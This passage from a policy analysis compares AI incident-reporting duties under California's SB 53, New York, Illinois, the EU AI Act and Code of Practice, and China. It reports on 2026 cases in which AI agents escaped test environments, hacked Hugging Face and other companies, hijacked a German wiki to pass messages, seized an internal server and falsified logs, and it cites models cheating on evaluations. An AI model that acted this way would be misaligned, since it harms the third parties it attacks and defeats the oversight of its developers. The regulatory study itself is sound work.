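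Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents. The known facts support this for Anthropic. Its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, but nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the models deceived Anthropic in the process. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real, which is worrying but not deceptive. Similarly, the OpenAI model got past its developer's controls when it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, but this counts under SB 53 only if the model used deception.

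The test therefore depends heavily on whether a model hides its actions. A developer whose agent breaks into a bank and causes less than $1 billion in losses has nothing to report if the agent accurately logs every step, but might have to report the incident if the agent falsifies the log.

### New York and Illinois

The same gap exists in New York and Illinois because, as Arnold and Llerena note, their laws share SB 53's definition. A developer can therefore decide once, for all three states, whether an event meets the threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois requirements as stronger, but if the definitions match, the stronger requirements must be in other provisions.

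The three states could apply the same wording differently. Snow's statement does not bind officials in New York or Illinois, who could decide that falsifying logs does demonstrate materially increased risk. If California amends its definition, the other two states' definitions will stay the same until their own legislatures change them.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The most direct remedy is to remove the harm requirement for the most serious events. In their commentary for LawAI, Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm follows. They also suggest adding events that can be reported without proving deception or loss of control, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in high-risk fields like biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. The common test is whether the information would change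 what the government or the public believes about the risks.

This would make many near misses reportable. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May and had taken control of one of the company's internal servers by early July. Both were security failures, although neither was known to have hurt anyone outside the company.

If near-miss reports had been required under SB 53's 15-day deadline, only a report on the May events would have reached Cal OES before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have arrived by about mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, when the attack was already under way, and one on the server takeover, found on July 5, would have been due on July 20. The report on the May events could have prevented the attack only if the OpenAI team that saw them had recognized them as reportable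 and someone at Cal OES had known how to respond. The better argument for near-miss reports is that they would have shown officials a pattern and required OpenAI to put its scattered observations in one place.

Broad criteria are hard to apply because a developer cannot easily tell in advance what would change a regulator's mind. "Unexpected" could describe much of what happens in AI research. A workable rule would need to name more specific events, such as an agent gaining unauthorized access to a computer. A developer can check whether this happened without deciding what the agent intended or how much catastrophic risk has increased.

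Arnold and Llerena would let an agency fill in these details by regulation, adding new kinds of events as they appear and removing others once experts understand them well. SB 53 gives no agency that power. Cal OES can accept federal reporting standards but cannot change what counts as an incident. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of the models and developers subject to the law, so it leaves out the definition of an incident, which mattered most in 2026.

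### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had declined to support until after Newsom signed it. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defines a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

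OpenAI's wording is much easier to apply than SB 53's deception test because it does not require injury, deception or an estimate of catastrophic risk. The word "could" also suggests that an unsuccessful attempt might count. But the wording is limited to third parties and to confidential information, so it would miss several kinds of events a regulator might want to know about. The table compares the most literal readings of the current law and two possible changes.

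| Event | SB 53 now | Loss of control reportable without harm | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a server inside OpenAI | Only if deception shows increased catastrophic risk | Probably yes | Probably not, because no third party is involved |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a company's database | No | Arguable, because Anthropic wrongly told the model it was offline | Yes |
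| Agents hijack a German website | No | Probably yes | Only if confidential information was at risk |
| Outsiders steal a frontier model's weights | No, unless someone is hurt | No, unless the law also lists theft | No, because the victim is the developer |

OpenAI's own proposal would have required the company to report the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the server takeover that preceded it. The proposal would also not cover a model that gave dangerous help with a biological weapon. It makes sense as an additional reporting category but would be a poor replacement for the existing ones.

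Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the extra staff and monitoring would cost smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he adds that the rules may be needed anyway. His objection applies mainly to the proposed monitoring, since a short report costs little once a company knows what happened. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes most small companies.

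The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries was still in place in December.

### The governor's review and Assembly Bill 1

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend updates to California's AI safety laws, including the definition of a reportable incident. The agencies delivered their recommendations on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One recommendation is to "expand safety incident reporting", but the governor's list of the main proposals does not include a new definition of a reportable incident. The agencies cannot change the statute themselves.

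That leaves the work to legislators. On December 1, Newsom said that four of them had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. Xavier Becerra, who will soon succeed him, called the report "a starting point" and promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Neither man has publicly committed to particular wording.

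Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, introduced when the new legislature met in the second week of December, would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of 2026. The legislature can begin work on it in January.

For the Hugging Face breach, the change to loss of control matters far more than a lower casualty threshold. Nobody was injured, so a lower threshold would not by itself have made the breach reportable. It would make the deception category easier to meet, because a developer would have to consider whether the incident showed an increased risk of seriously injuring one person. But SB 53 also uses "catastrophic risk" to determine what large developers must assess and limit in their safety frameworks. If legislators lowered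 the number throughout the law, those frameworks would have to cover any serious injury instead of only mass-casualty events, which is a much larger task. Legislators could avoid this by writing a separate threshold for incident reports.

### The cost of reporting too much

Cal OES has defended a narrow definition, with a spokesperson telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. This limit is sensible for ordinary cybercrime. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, the theft reveals nothing about its models, and other laws already deal with data breaches. The limit is harder to justify for the Hugging Face breach, in which an AI company's own models carried out the attack. A law can separate the two cases by making an incident reportable when a frontier model carried out the unauthorized act.

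A careless definition of loss of control could still produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If each attempt were reportable, developers would spend their time documenting minor misbehavior. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report a developer submits, so its staff would have to read them all and could overlook the few important cases.

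A definition based on unauthorized access to other people's systems would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's July search found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000, and a wider search later found a fourth. These figures are a rough guide because they come only from one company's cybersecurity tests, but they suggest that California could drop the harm requirement for such events without overwhelming Cal OES.

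A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that companies are not put at a disadvantage for searching carefully. They also propose reserving rapid reporting for the few incidents that need an emergency response. For other incidents, a developer could send a simple notice while it deals with the problem and a full account afterward.

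*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, the state should accept some reports that turn out to be unimportant, even though each takes a few hours of work, because a missing report can leave officials writing rules for a kind of failure they have never seen.

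Even a much broader definition would leave out incidents that no frontier developer could report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model behind it might be too small to count as a frontier model, and the model's developer might have no record of the attack. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models. SB 53 allows the public to send reports to Cal OES, but only about critical safety incidents, which by definition involve a frontier model.

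## Which events must be reported in the EU and China

In the European Union, a developer must report an incident if it led to certain kinds of harm, and a break-in by an AI agent does not clearly count as one of them. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidance, but it is not legally binding. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but in late November *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the company had to.

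Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models. They must monitor and record serious incidents, and promptly tell the AI Office the relevant facts and how the problem might be corrected. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of four outcomes.

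The table compares these outcomes with the facts of the Hugging Face breach. The middle column comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). That draft covers a separate duty on high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, but the four outcomes are the same.

| Outcome in Article 3(49) | The Commission's draft reading for high-risk systems | The Hugging Face breach |
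|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospital stays and temporary impairment of a body function | No one hurt |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes essential records that no one can restore | Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | No public evidence of this |
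| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property can no longer serve its purpose | Disputed |

In the EU, one death is enough to require a report, while SB 53's category for catastrophic harm requires far more. The harm can also be indirect, as in the Commission's example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis.

The condition for critical infrastructure is much stricter, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If an agent cut off a city's electricity for two days and engineers restored it without lasting damage, the developer would have to report the blackout only if it also led to one of the other outcomes, such as a patient's death.

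The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission's draft adds that condition to keep minor cases from overwhelming the authorities. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copied millions of people's personal data might meet the condition. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 exposed no personal data.

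### Why the definition fits models badly

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is essentially a set of trained parameters, while a system is a model set up for some use, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications. LawAI explains that legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They reused the existing definition of a serious incident unchanged. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that the definition refers only to AI systems.

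Defining reportable incidents by a list of harms works fairly well for a system with a fixed purpose. If a hospital uses a program to sort patients by urgency, the main danger is that it sorts them wrongly and someone is hurt. But the rules for frontier models are meant to control risks that could spread across society, and such a risk can become apparent without anyone being hurt. If an agent escapes from a test environment and falsifies its logs, its developer has learned of an important risk, even if the only damage is a few days of repair work.

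"Serious harm to property" is the outcome that comes closest to covering the Hugging Face breach. LawAI thinks "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least in the rules for AI systems. On that reading, the definition alone did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because its agents damaged no physical object.

The Commission's draft does not limit property to physical objects, but its test for serious damage is easiest to apply to them. Damage is serious if the property can no longer be used for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The machines the agents compromised presumably worked as before once Hugging Face had rebuilt them. The agents also copied four private code repositories, which have no purchase price and which Hugging Face still has. Other factors in the draft suggest the damage was serious, including "ripple effects"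 on related operations, since many companies depend on Hugging Face's models and datasets.

Some people would still call this harm to property. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that classifies news reports about AI incidents. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), describes the breach as "harm to property and disruption". An AI wrote that description and it is not an official OECD view, so it would carry little weight in court. But the OECD defines a serious AI incident in almost the same way as the Act, and the Commission tries to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's, so the broader reading is at least a natural one.

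The dispute would matter even more if an agent permanently erased a company's records and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone. If data count as property, the developer would have to tell the AI Office. Otherwise, the incident would involve none of the four outcomes unless the records were essential to critical infrastructure or their loss infringed people's rights on a large scale.

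### How the Commission added cybersecurity breaches

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach, the European Commission addressed the problem in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Paragraph 103 applies the four outcomes to incidents caused by models as well as systems. It also extends the reporting duty to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", whether or not any of the four outcomes follows. The Commission's examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", which means that someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of a secure environment.

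The Commission justifies this by pointing to two other duties in Article 55. Developers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, and they must protect the models and the physical infrastructure from attack. A serious breach may show that a developer has failed to meet either duty.

The same addition appears in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts helped draft it, and the Commission approved it. Measure 9.3 requires signatories, which include OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" it.

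Neither document is binding law. The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act, and a court could disagree. They still matter because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a company that ignores the guidelines can expect a dispute with it.

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission gives companies reasons to sign it. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. A company that does not sign must show in other ways that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and a company that broke Measure 9.3 would not automatically have broken the law. To fine it, the Commission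 would probably have to show that the incident was "serious" under Article 55 itself, and the definition of that term is disputed.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The most obvious case is an attack on the developer, such as the theft of a model's weights. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure that OpenAI did not own. The same question arises for other developers. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

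LawAI argues that the model may be the attacker. Its first argument, that "self-exfiltration" describes something a model does, is weaker than it looks, because a model that copies its own weights still breaches its developer's security, and the weights are what it takes. The wording of the Code provides better support. The test in Measure 9.3 is whether the involvement of a company's model led to a breach, and the measure does not specify whose systems the breach affected. The Code also lists cyber offenses by models among the systemic risks that developers must address. The Commission's reference to the duty to reduce systemic risks also supports this reading, since a model that attacks other companies is one of those risks.

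Read literally, the guidelines may apply more easily to the incident earlier in July, when agents took control of a server inside OpenAI, than to the attack on Hugging Face. If that server was part of the infrastructure for the models, the incident was a breach of the kind the guidelines describe. The wording that OpenAI later proposed in California would probably cover only the attack on Hugging Face.

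The breach must also be "serious", which the guidelines do not define for cybersecurity. LawAI points to the large number of agents, their escape from controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and the falsified transcripts. These facts show how badly OpenAI's controls failed but reveal little about the damage to Hugging Face, which was limited. Judging seriousness by the failure of controls is sensible if the purpose is to learn about dangerous models, but a company could reasonably have expected the test to be about damage.

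#### The unreleased model

If the Act covers only models on the EU market, the research model behind most of the attack could not have triggered a report on its own. LawAI therefore bases the duty to report on the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. LawAI argues that Sol's smaller part in the breach is enough because both the Act's definition and the Code include the words "directly or indirectly". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, also emphasizes that Sol is available in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents.

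The argument still requires Sol to have been at least some kind of cause. In its draft for high-risk systems, the European Commission treats an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. OpenAI could argue that the research model's agents would have broken into Hugging Face even without Sol. The Commission could reply that the attack would have taken a somewhat different form, which may satisfy the test. If a released model had only summarized a few files for the attackers, it would be much harder to argue that the model was a cause.

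Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank CEP, takes the opposite view from LawAI in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Küsters notes that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty relates to market access. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained.

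OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but LawAI does not think this excuses the company from reporting. The Act requires developers to test their models against attacks and misuse, and the Code calls for them to measure a model's full capabilities. Exempting such tests would leave out the situations in which a dangerous ability is most likely to appear.

The breach therefore looks reportable under the Code, which OpenAI had signed. The case is much weaker under the Act's own definition, because it depends on Sol's part in the attack and on either a broad reading of "property" or the Commission's addition.

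### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

Both LawAI and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirm that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also told the Commission about its three incidents. In a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, a Commission official said that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. For OpenAI, this can only mean before its own part in the breach became public, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on July 16.

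The notification does not prove that OpenAI believed it had a duty to report. The European Commission expects developers of frontier models to report proactively, in addition to reporting serious incidents. A company could tell the AI Office about an event for that reason, or because the event was about to become news, while maintaining that the law did not require a report.

OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident by September 18. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A month later, LawAI still described the incident as unreported and noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had told the AI Office about the break-in at the Australian health portal.

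No one outside OpenAI knows why it treated the two cases differently. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach appears to be the worst of its known incidents. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. Both explanations are plausible guesses based on which incidents OpenAI reported.

A third incident makes the pattern harder to interpret because accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent a report about the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident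 report on the hijacked German wiki*. Eleven days after his confirmation, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The account based on Regnier's confirmation is probably more reliable, although the two accounts could refer to different stages or kinds of report.

If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, a narrow reading of the law cannot fully explain its silence about RubyGems. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a disused wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the reporting categories. RubyGems suffered more disruption. It suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

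OpenAI may disagree about what its agents did. It told the news agency AFP that they used RubyGems only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. On that account, there was no serious breach to report. OpenAI also said it is still investigating how its agents behave during training, so the agents may have been running on an unreleased model. It may also not have known about its role until the outside researchers published their findings on September 11. That would explain why it had not reported in May, but not why LawAI could still find no report in October.

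### How broadly to read the law

The case for a broad reading starts from the duty's purpose, which is to tell the AI Office about dangers it cannot see for itself. As in California, a duty limited to deaths and physical damage would mostly produce reports of events that were already public. EU courts consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, which lawyers call a purposive reading. LawAI relies on this to argue that the definition of a serious incident should suit models as well as systems. The Code itself recommends a purposive reading because AI is developing so quickly.

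DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, which makes it difficult to set up a reporting process. Companies have good reason to object, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the law should make clear what a company must do before it faces a fine that large.

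The NIS2 Directive, an EU law on cybersecurity in important sectors, strengthens the objection because it requires organizations to report incidents that have caused severe disruption or are "capable of causing" it. EU legislators therefore knew how to write a duty that covers potential harm, but in the AI Act they chose the words "leads to". A court might hesitate to add near misses that they had left out.

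For serious cybersecurity breaches, though, companies had fair warning. The Commission published its interpretation a year before it could impose fines, and OpenAI agreed to the same rule when it signed the Code. Reporting is also less risky than it may seem, because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data breach rules, where notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that the principle has yet to be proven in practice.

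The objection is much stronger for events that neither the guidelines nor the Code clearly mentions, such as a model that evades its developer's control but attacks no one. The Commission could reasonably ask for information about such an event, but fining a company for not volunteering that information would be difficult to justify under the current text.

LawAI wants the Commission to amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and to say whether near misses do. It would also extend reporting to other dangers, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. It would include near misses that indicate a "material increase in systemic risk". That condition could have the same problem LawAI sees in SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is that a developer cannot judge it with confidence. The EU would do better to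 use the approach LawAI recommends for California, which replaces the test with a list of observable events, including any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls.

GovAI, a research organization, recommends making near misses reportable in the EU and the American states, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Commission could clarify some of this in new guidelines, but those would only be its interpretation of the Act. Settling the matter would require an amendment or a court ruling. MLex reports that the 2026 incidents have led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act should cover models still in testing.

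### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Like Article 55, Article 73 requires companies to report "serious incidents", but it applies to high-risk AI systems, including some used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical care. Providers of these systems report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, whereas developers of frontier models report to the AI Office.

One event could trigger both duties. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks emergency calls using another company's frontier model, and the program gives a heart attack a low priority because the model misinterpreted the caller's words. If the patient dies as a result, the seller would report to the national authority under Article 73. The model's developer would report to the AI Office under Article 55, because its model had indirectly led to a death.

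The Commission has explained the four outcomes in detail only in its draft guidance on Article 73. It released the draft with a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields stresses that the draft does not cover Article 55. A frontier developer can use the draft as a clue to what "serious harm to property" means, but cannot assume that the AI Office will apply the same test to a model.

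Article 73 requires less reporting where other EU laws already require reports. For example, if a high-risk system is a medical device, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Other harms fall under the medical device rules.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force and postponed many obligations for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

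It is less certain whether the amendment changed Article 73's own start date. In September, *Article 73* in an online reference edition of the EU AI Act still gave the date as August 2, 2026. Even if that date is formally correct, the article probably has little practical effect until the rules that make these systems "high-risk" apply. The postponement does not affect frontier developers' duty under Article 55.

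### China

China had a reporting rule for general-purpose AI before the EU did. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the EU had adopted such rules by July 2025. China's August 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies that provide AI services to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

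Whether an incident must be reported depends on what the AI produces in China, and mainly on the harm that follows in the EU. If a chatbot generates text that Chinese law prohibits, the company must report it even if no one has read it or been hurt by it. In the EU, the company would have to report the same text only if it led to one of the four outcomes, for example by persuading someone to take a fatal dose of a medicine.

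The Hugging Face breach would be a poor fit for the Chinese rule. The agents broke into computers and stole credentials, which is illegal conduct but not illegal content in the usual sense. They were also running in an internal test, not a service for users, so the rule might not have applied at all. China's general cybersecurity rules, which require network operators to report security incidents, would more naturally cover a break-in by either a person or an AI agent.

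A 2025 action plan from China's foreign ministry also supports sharing information about AI threats and developing emergency responses at the global level. Wei and Heim, who cite the plan, consider it uncertain how China will put it into practice.

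## What a report contains, when it is due and who can use it

A developer's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the law and sometimes on the kind of harm. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, but California gives developers 15 days to report one, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The vetoed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, which the law firm Fisher Phillips called "aggressive" in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

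The state deadlines in the table come from SB 53's reporting section (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The deadlines for the EU's voluntary Code of Practice come from act legal and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The last two rows cover U.S. House bills before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026).

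| Law or bill | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
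| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Becoming aware of the incident | AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Becoming aware of the incident | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Knowing or reasonably believing that it occurred | Secretary of Commerce |

Under the Code, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still be spreading. The AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed number of days.

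All three state laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This notice goes to an "appropriate" authority, such as the police, not necessarily to the agency that collects incident reports. Cal OES could therefore learn of an emergency two weeks after it was reported to the police on the first day.

### What counts as discovery

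SB 53 does not define "discovering". Suppose engineers learn on a Monday that an agent has injured someone, and the company's lawyers conclude three weeks later that this was a loss of control. If discovery means learning about the event, the company has already missed the 15-day deadline. If it means recognizing that the event is a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days from the lawyers' conclusion. The first reading fits the purpose of the deadline better, but the second is hard to rule out for the deception category, where the company has to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased.

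In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, whether or not anyone at the company has drawn that conclusion. New York has the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident occurred. New York's law does not specify which applies if the two dates differ, so a company could argue that it may wait for its own determination.

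None of the three states' reporting sections specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server takeover in July did not know what another team had seen in May. A company whose teams do not share such observations may sincerely believe it has discovered nothing. A company can also delay reporting because it wants to finish investigating first, as OpenAI did when it took about four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal. Under the Illinois test, an unfinished investigation would not be a reason to wait.

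The Code makes it harder for companies to remain unaware of harm their models cause. Signatories must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm. They must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that followed these rules would have had reason to look into the RubyGems attack soon after it was publicly announced in May, although nothing in the announcement pointed to OpenAI.

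Shorter deadlines could have given officials warning of the July attack on Hugging Face. If the server takeover that OpenAI found on July 5 had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8 under a 72-hour deadline, or by July 10 under the Code's five-day deadline. Officials would still have had only one to three days to understand the report and respond before the attack began.

### One incident, day by day

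Suppose in March 2027 an agent running on a large developer's released model breaks into a Belgian hospital's network while working on an unrelated task. It ignores its operator's instructions to stop, and it switches off several patient monitors, and a patient dies. The hospital restores its systems within a day. The developer, which sells the model in Europe and all three states, knows these facts on day 0, but the agent may still have access to two other hospitals.

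| Day | What is due | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent notice, because other patients are in imminent danger | An appropriate police or public safety authority, under all three state laws |
| 3 | Incident report | New York's office, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| 5 | Initial report on the cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| 7 | Initial report, or sooner because the danger is continuing | Secretary of Commerce, if the AI Incident Reporting Act were law |
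| 10 | Initial report on the death, if the first one left it out | AI Office |
| 15 | Incident report | Cal OES, and the Secretary of Homeland Security if the AI Kill Switch Act were law |
| 33 | First update, then one every four weeks until the incident is resolved | AI Office |
| 100 | Final report, if the developer resolves the incident on day 40 | AI Office |

The three states ask for almost the same information about the same kind of incident, so the developer would probably write one report by day 3 and could send it to California at the same time. From January 2027, California's longer deadline may therefore make little practical difference for companies also covered in New York or Illinois.

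### What the report contains

An SB 53 report has four parts: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. New York requires the same four. The Code lists nine items. The European Commission published a template with matching fields on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

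| Information | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date | Start and end dates | Not listed |
| When the developer discovered it | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| What happened | "Short and plain statement" | Chain of events, the model involved and the evidence | Detailed description |
| Who was harmed, and how | Not listed | Yes | Effects on national security or public safety |
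| Why it happened | Not listed | Root cause analysis, including failed safeguards | Known or suspected causes, including failed safeguards |
| The developer's response | Not listed | Yes, with any recommendations for authorities | In follow-up reports |
| Related near misses | Not listed | Patterns found in monitoring | Not listed |
| Internal use | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Later updates | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report | Required when important new information appears |

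The Code gives developers more than a few days to explain an incident fully. They can provide the root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses after the initial report, but must record which of the other information is missing. They must keep their documentation for at least five years. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers frontier models, calls for companies to track relevant information in advance because it is often scattered and may be overwritten before they notice an incident.

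SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the report does not have to include that date. Cal OES could receive a report in September about an incident in June and be unable to tell from it whether the developer was on time. The Code has the same gap, which adding the discovery date to the form would fix.

#### What a short report would have left out

If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, 15 days after it connected the attack to its agents. It could have met the requirements by stating in a few sentences that, between July 11 and 13, agents in an internal test reached the internet and broke into another company's systems, and that OpenAI considered this a case of deception that increased catastrophic risk.

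Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report would leave open. Some are about how worrying the behavior was: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how difficult they were to stop. Others are about the company: how it detected the breach and how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned the victims. Officials would also need to know whether any harm was continuing and when the company planned to resume testing.

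The question about earlier incidents would have been especially revealing, because to answer it OpenAI would have had to look for the observations from May and June that it left out of its first public statement. The chain of events and root cause analysis that the Code calls for should bring out much of this. But even the Code does not specifically call for an account of how the developer detected the incident, and a company could start its chain of events later than it should.

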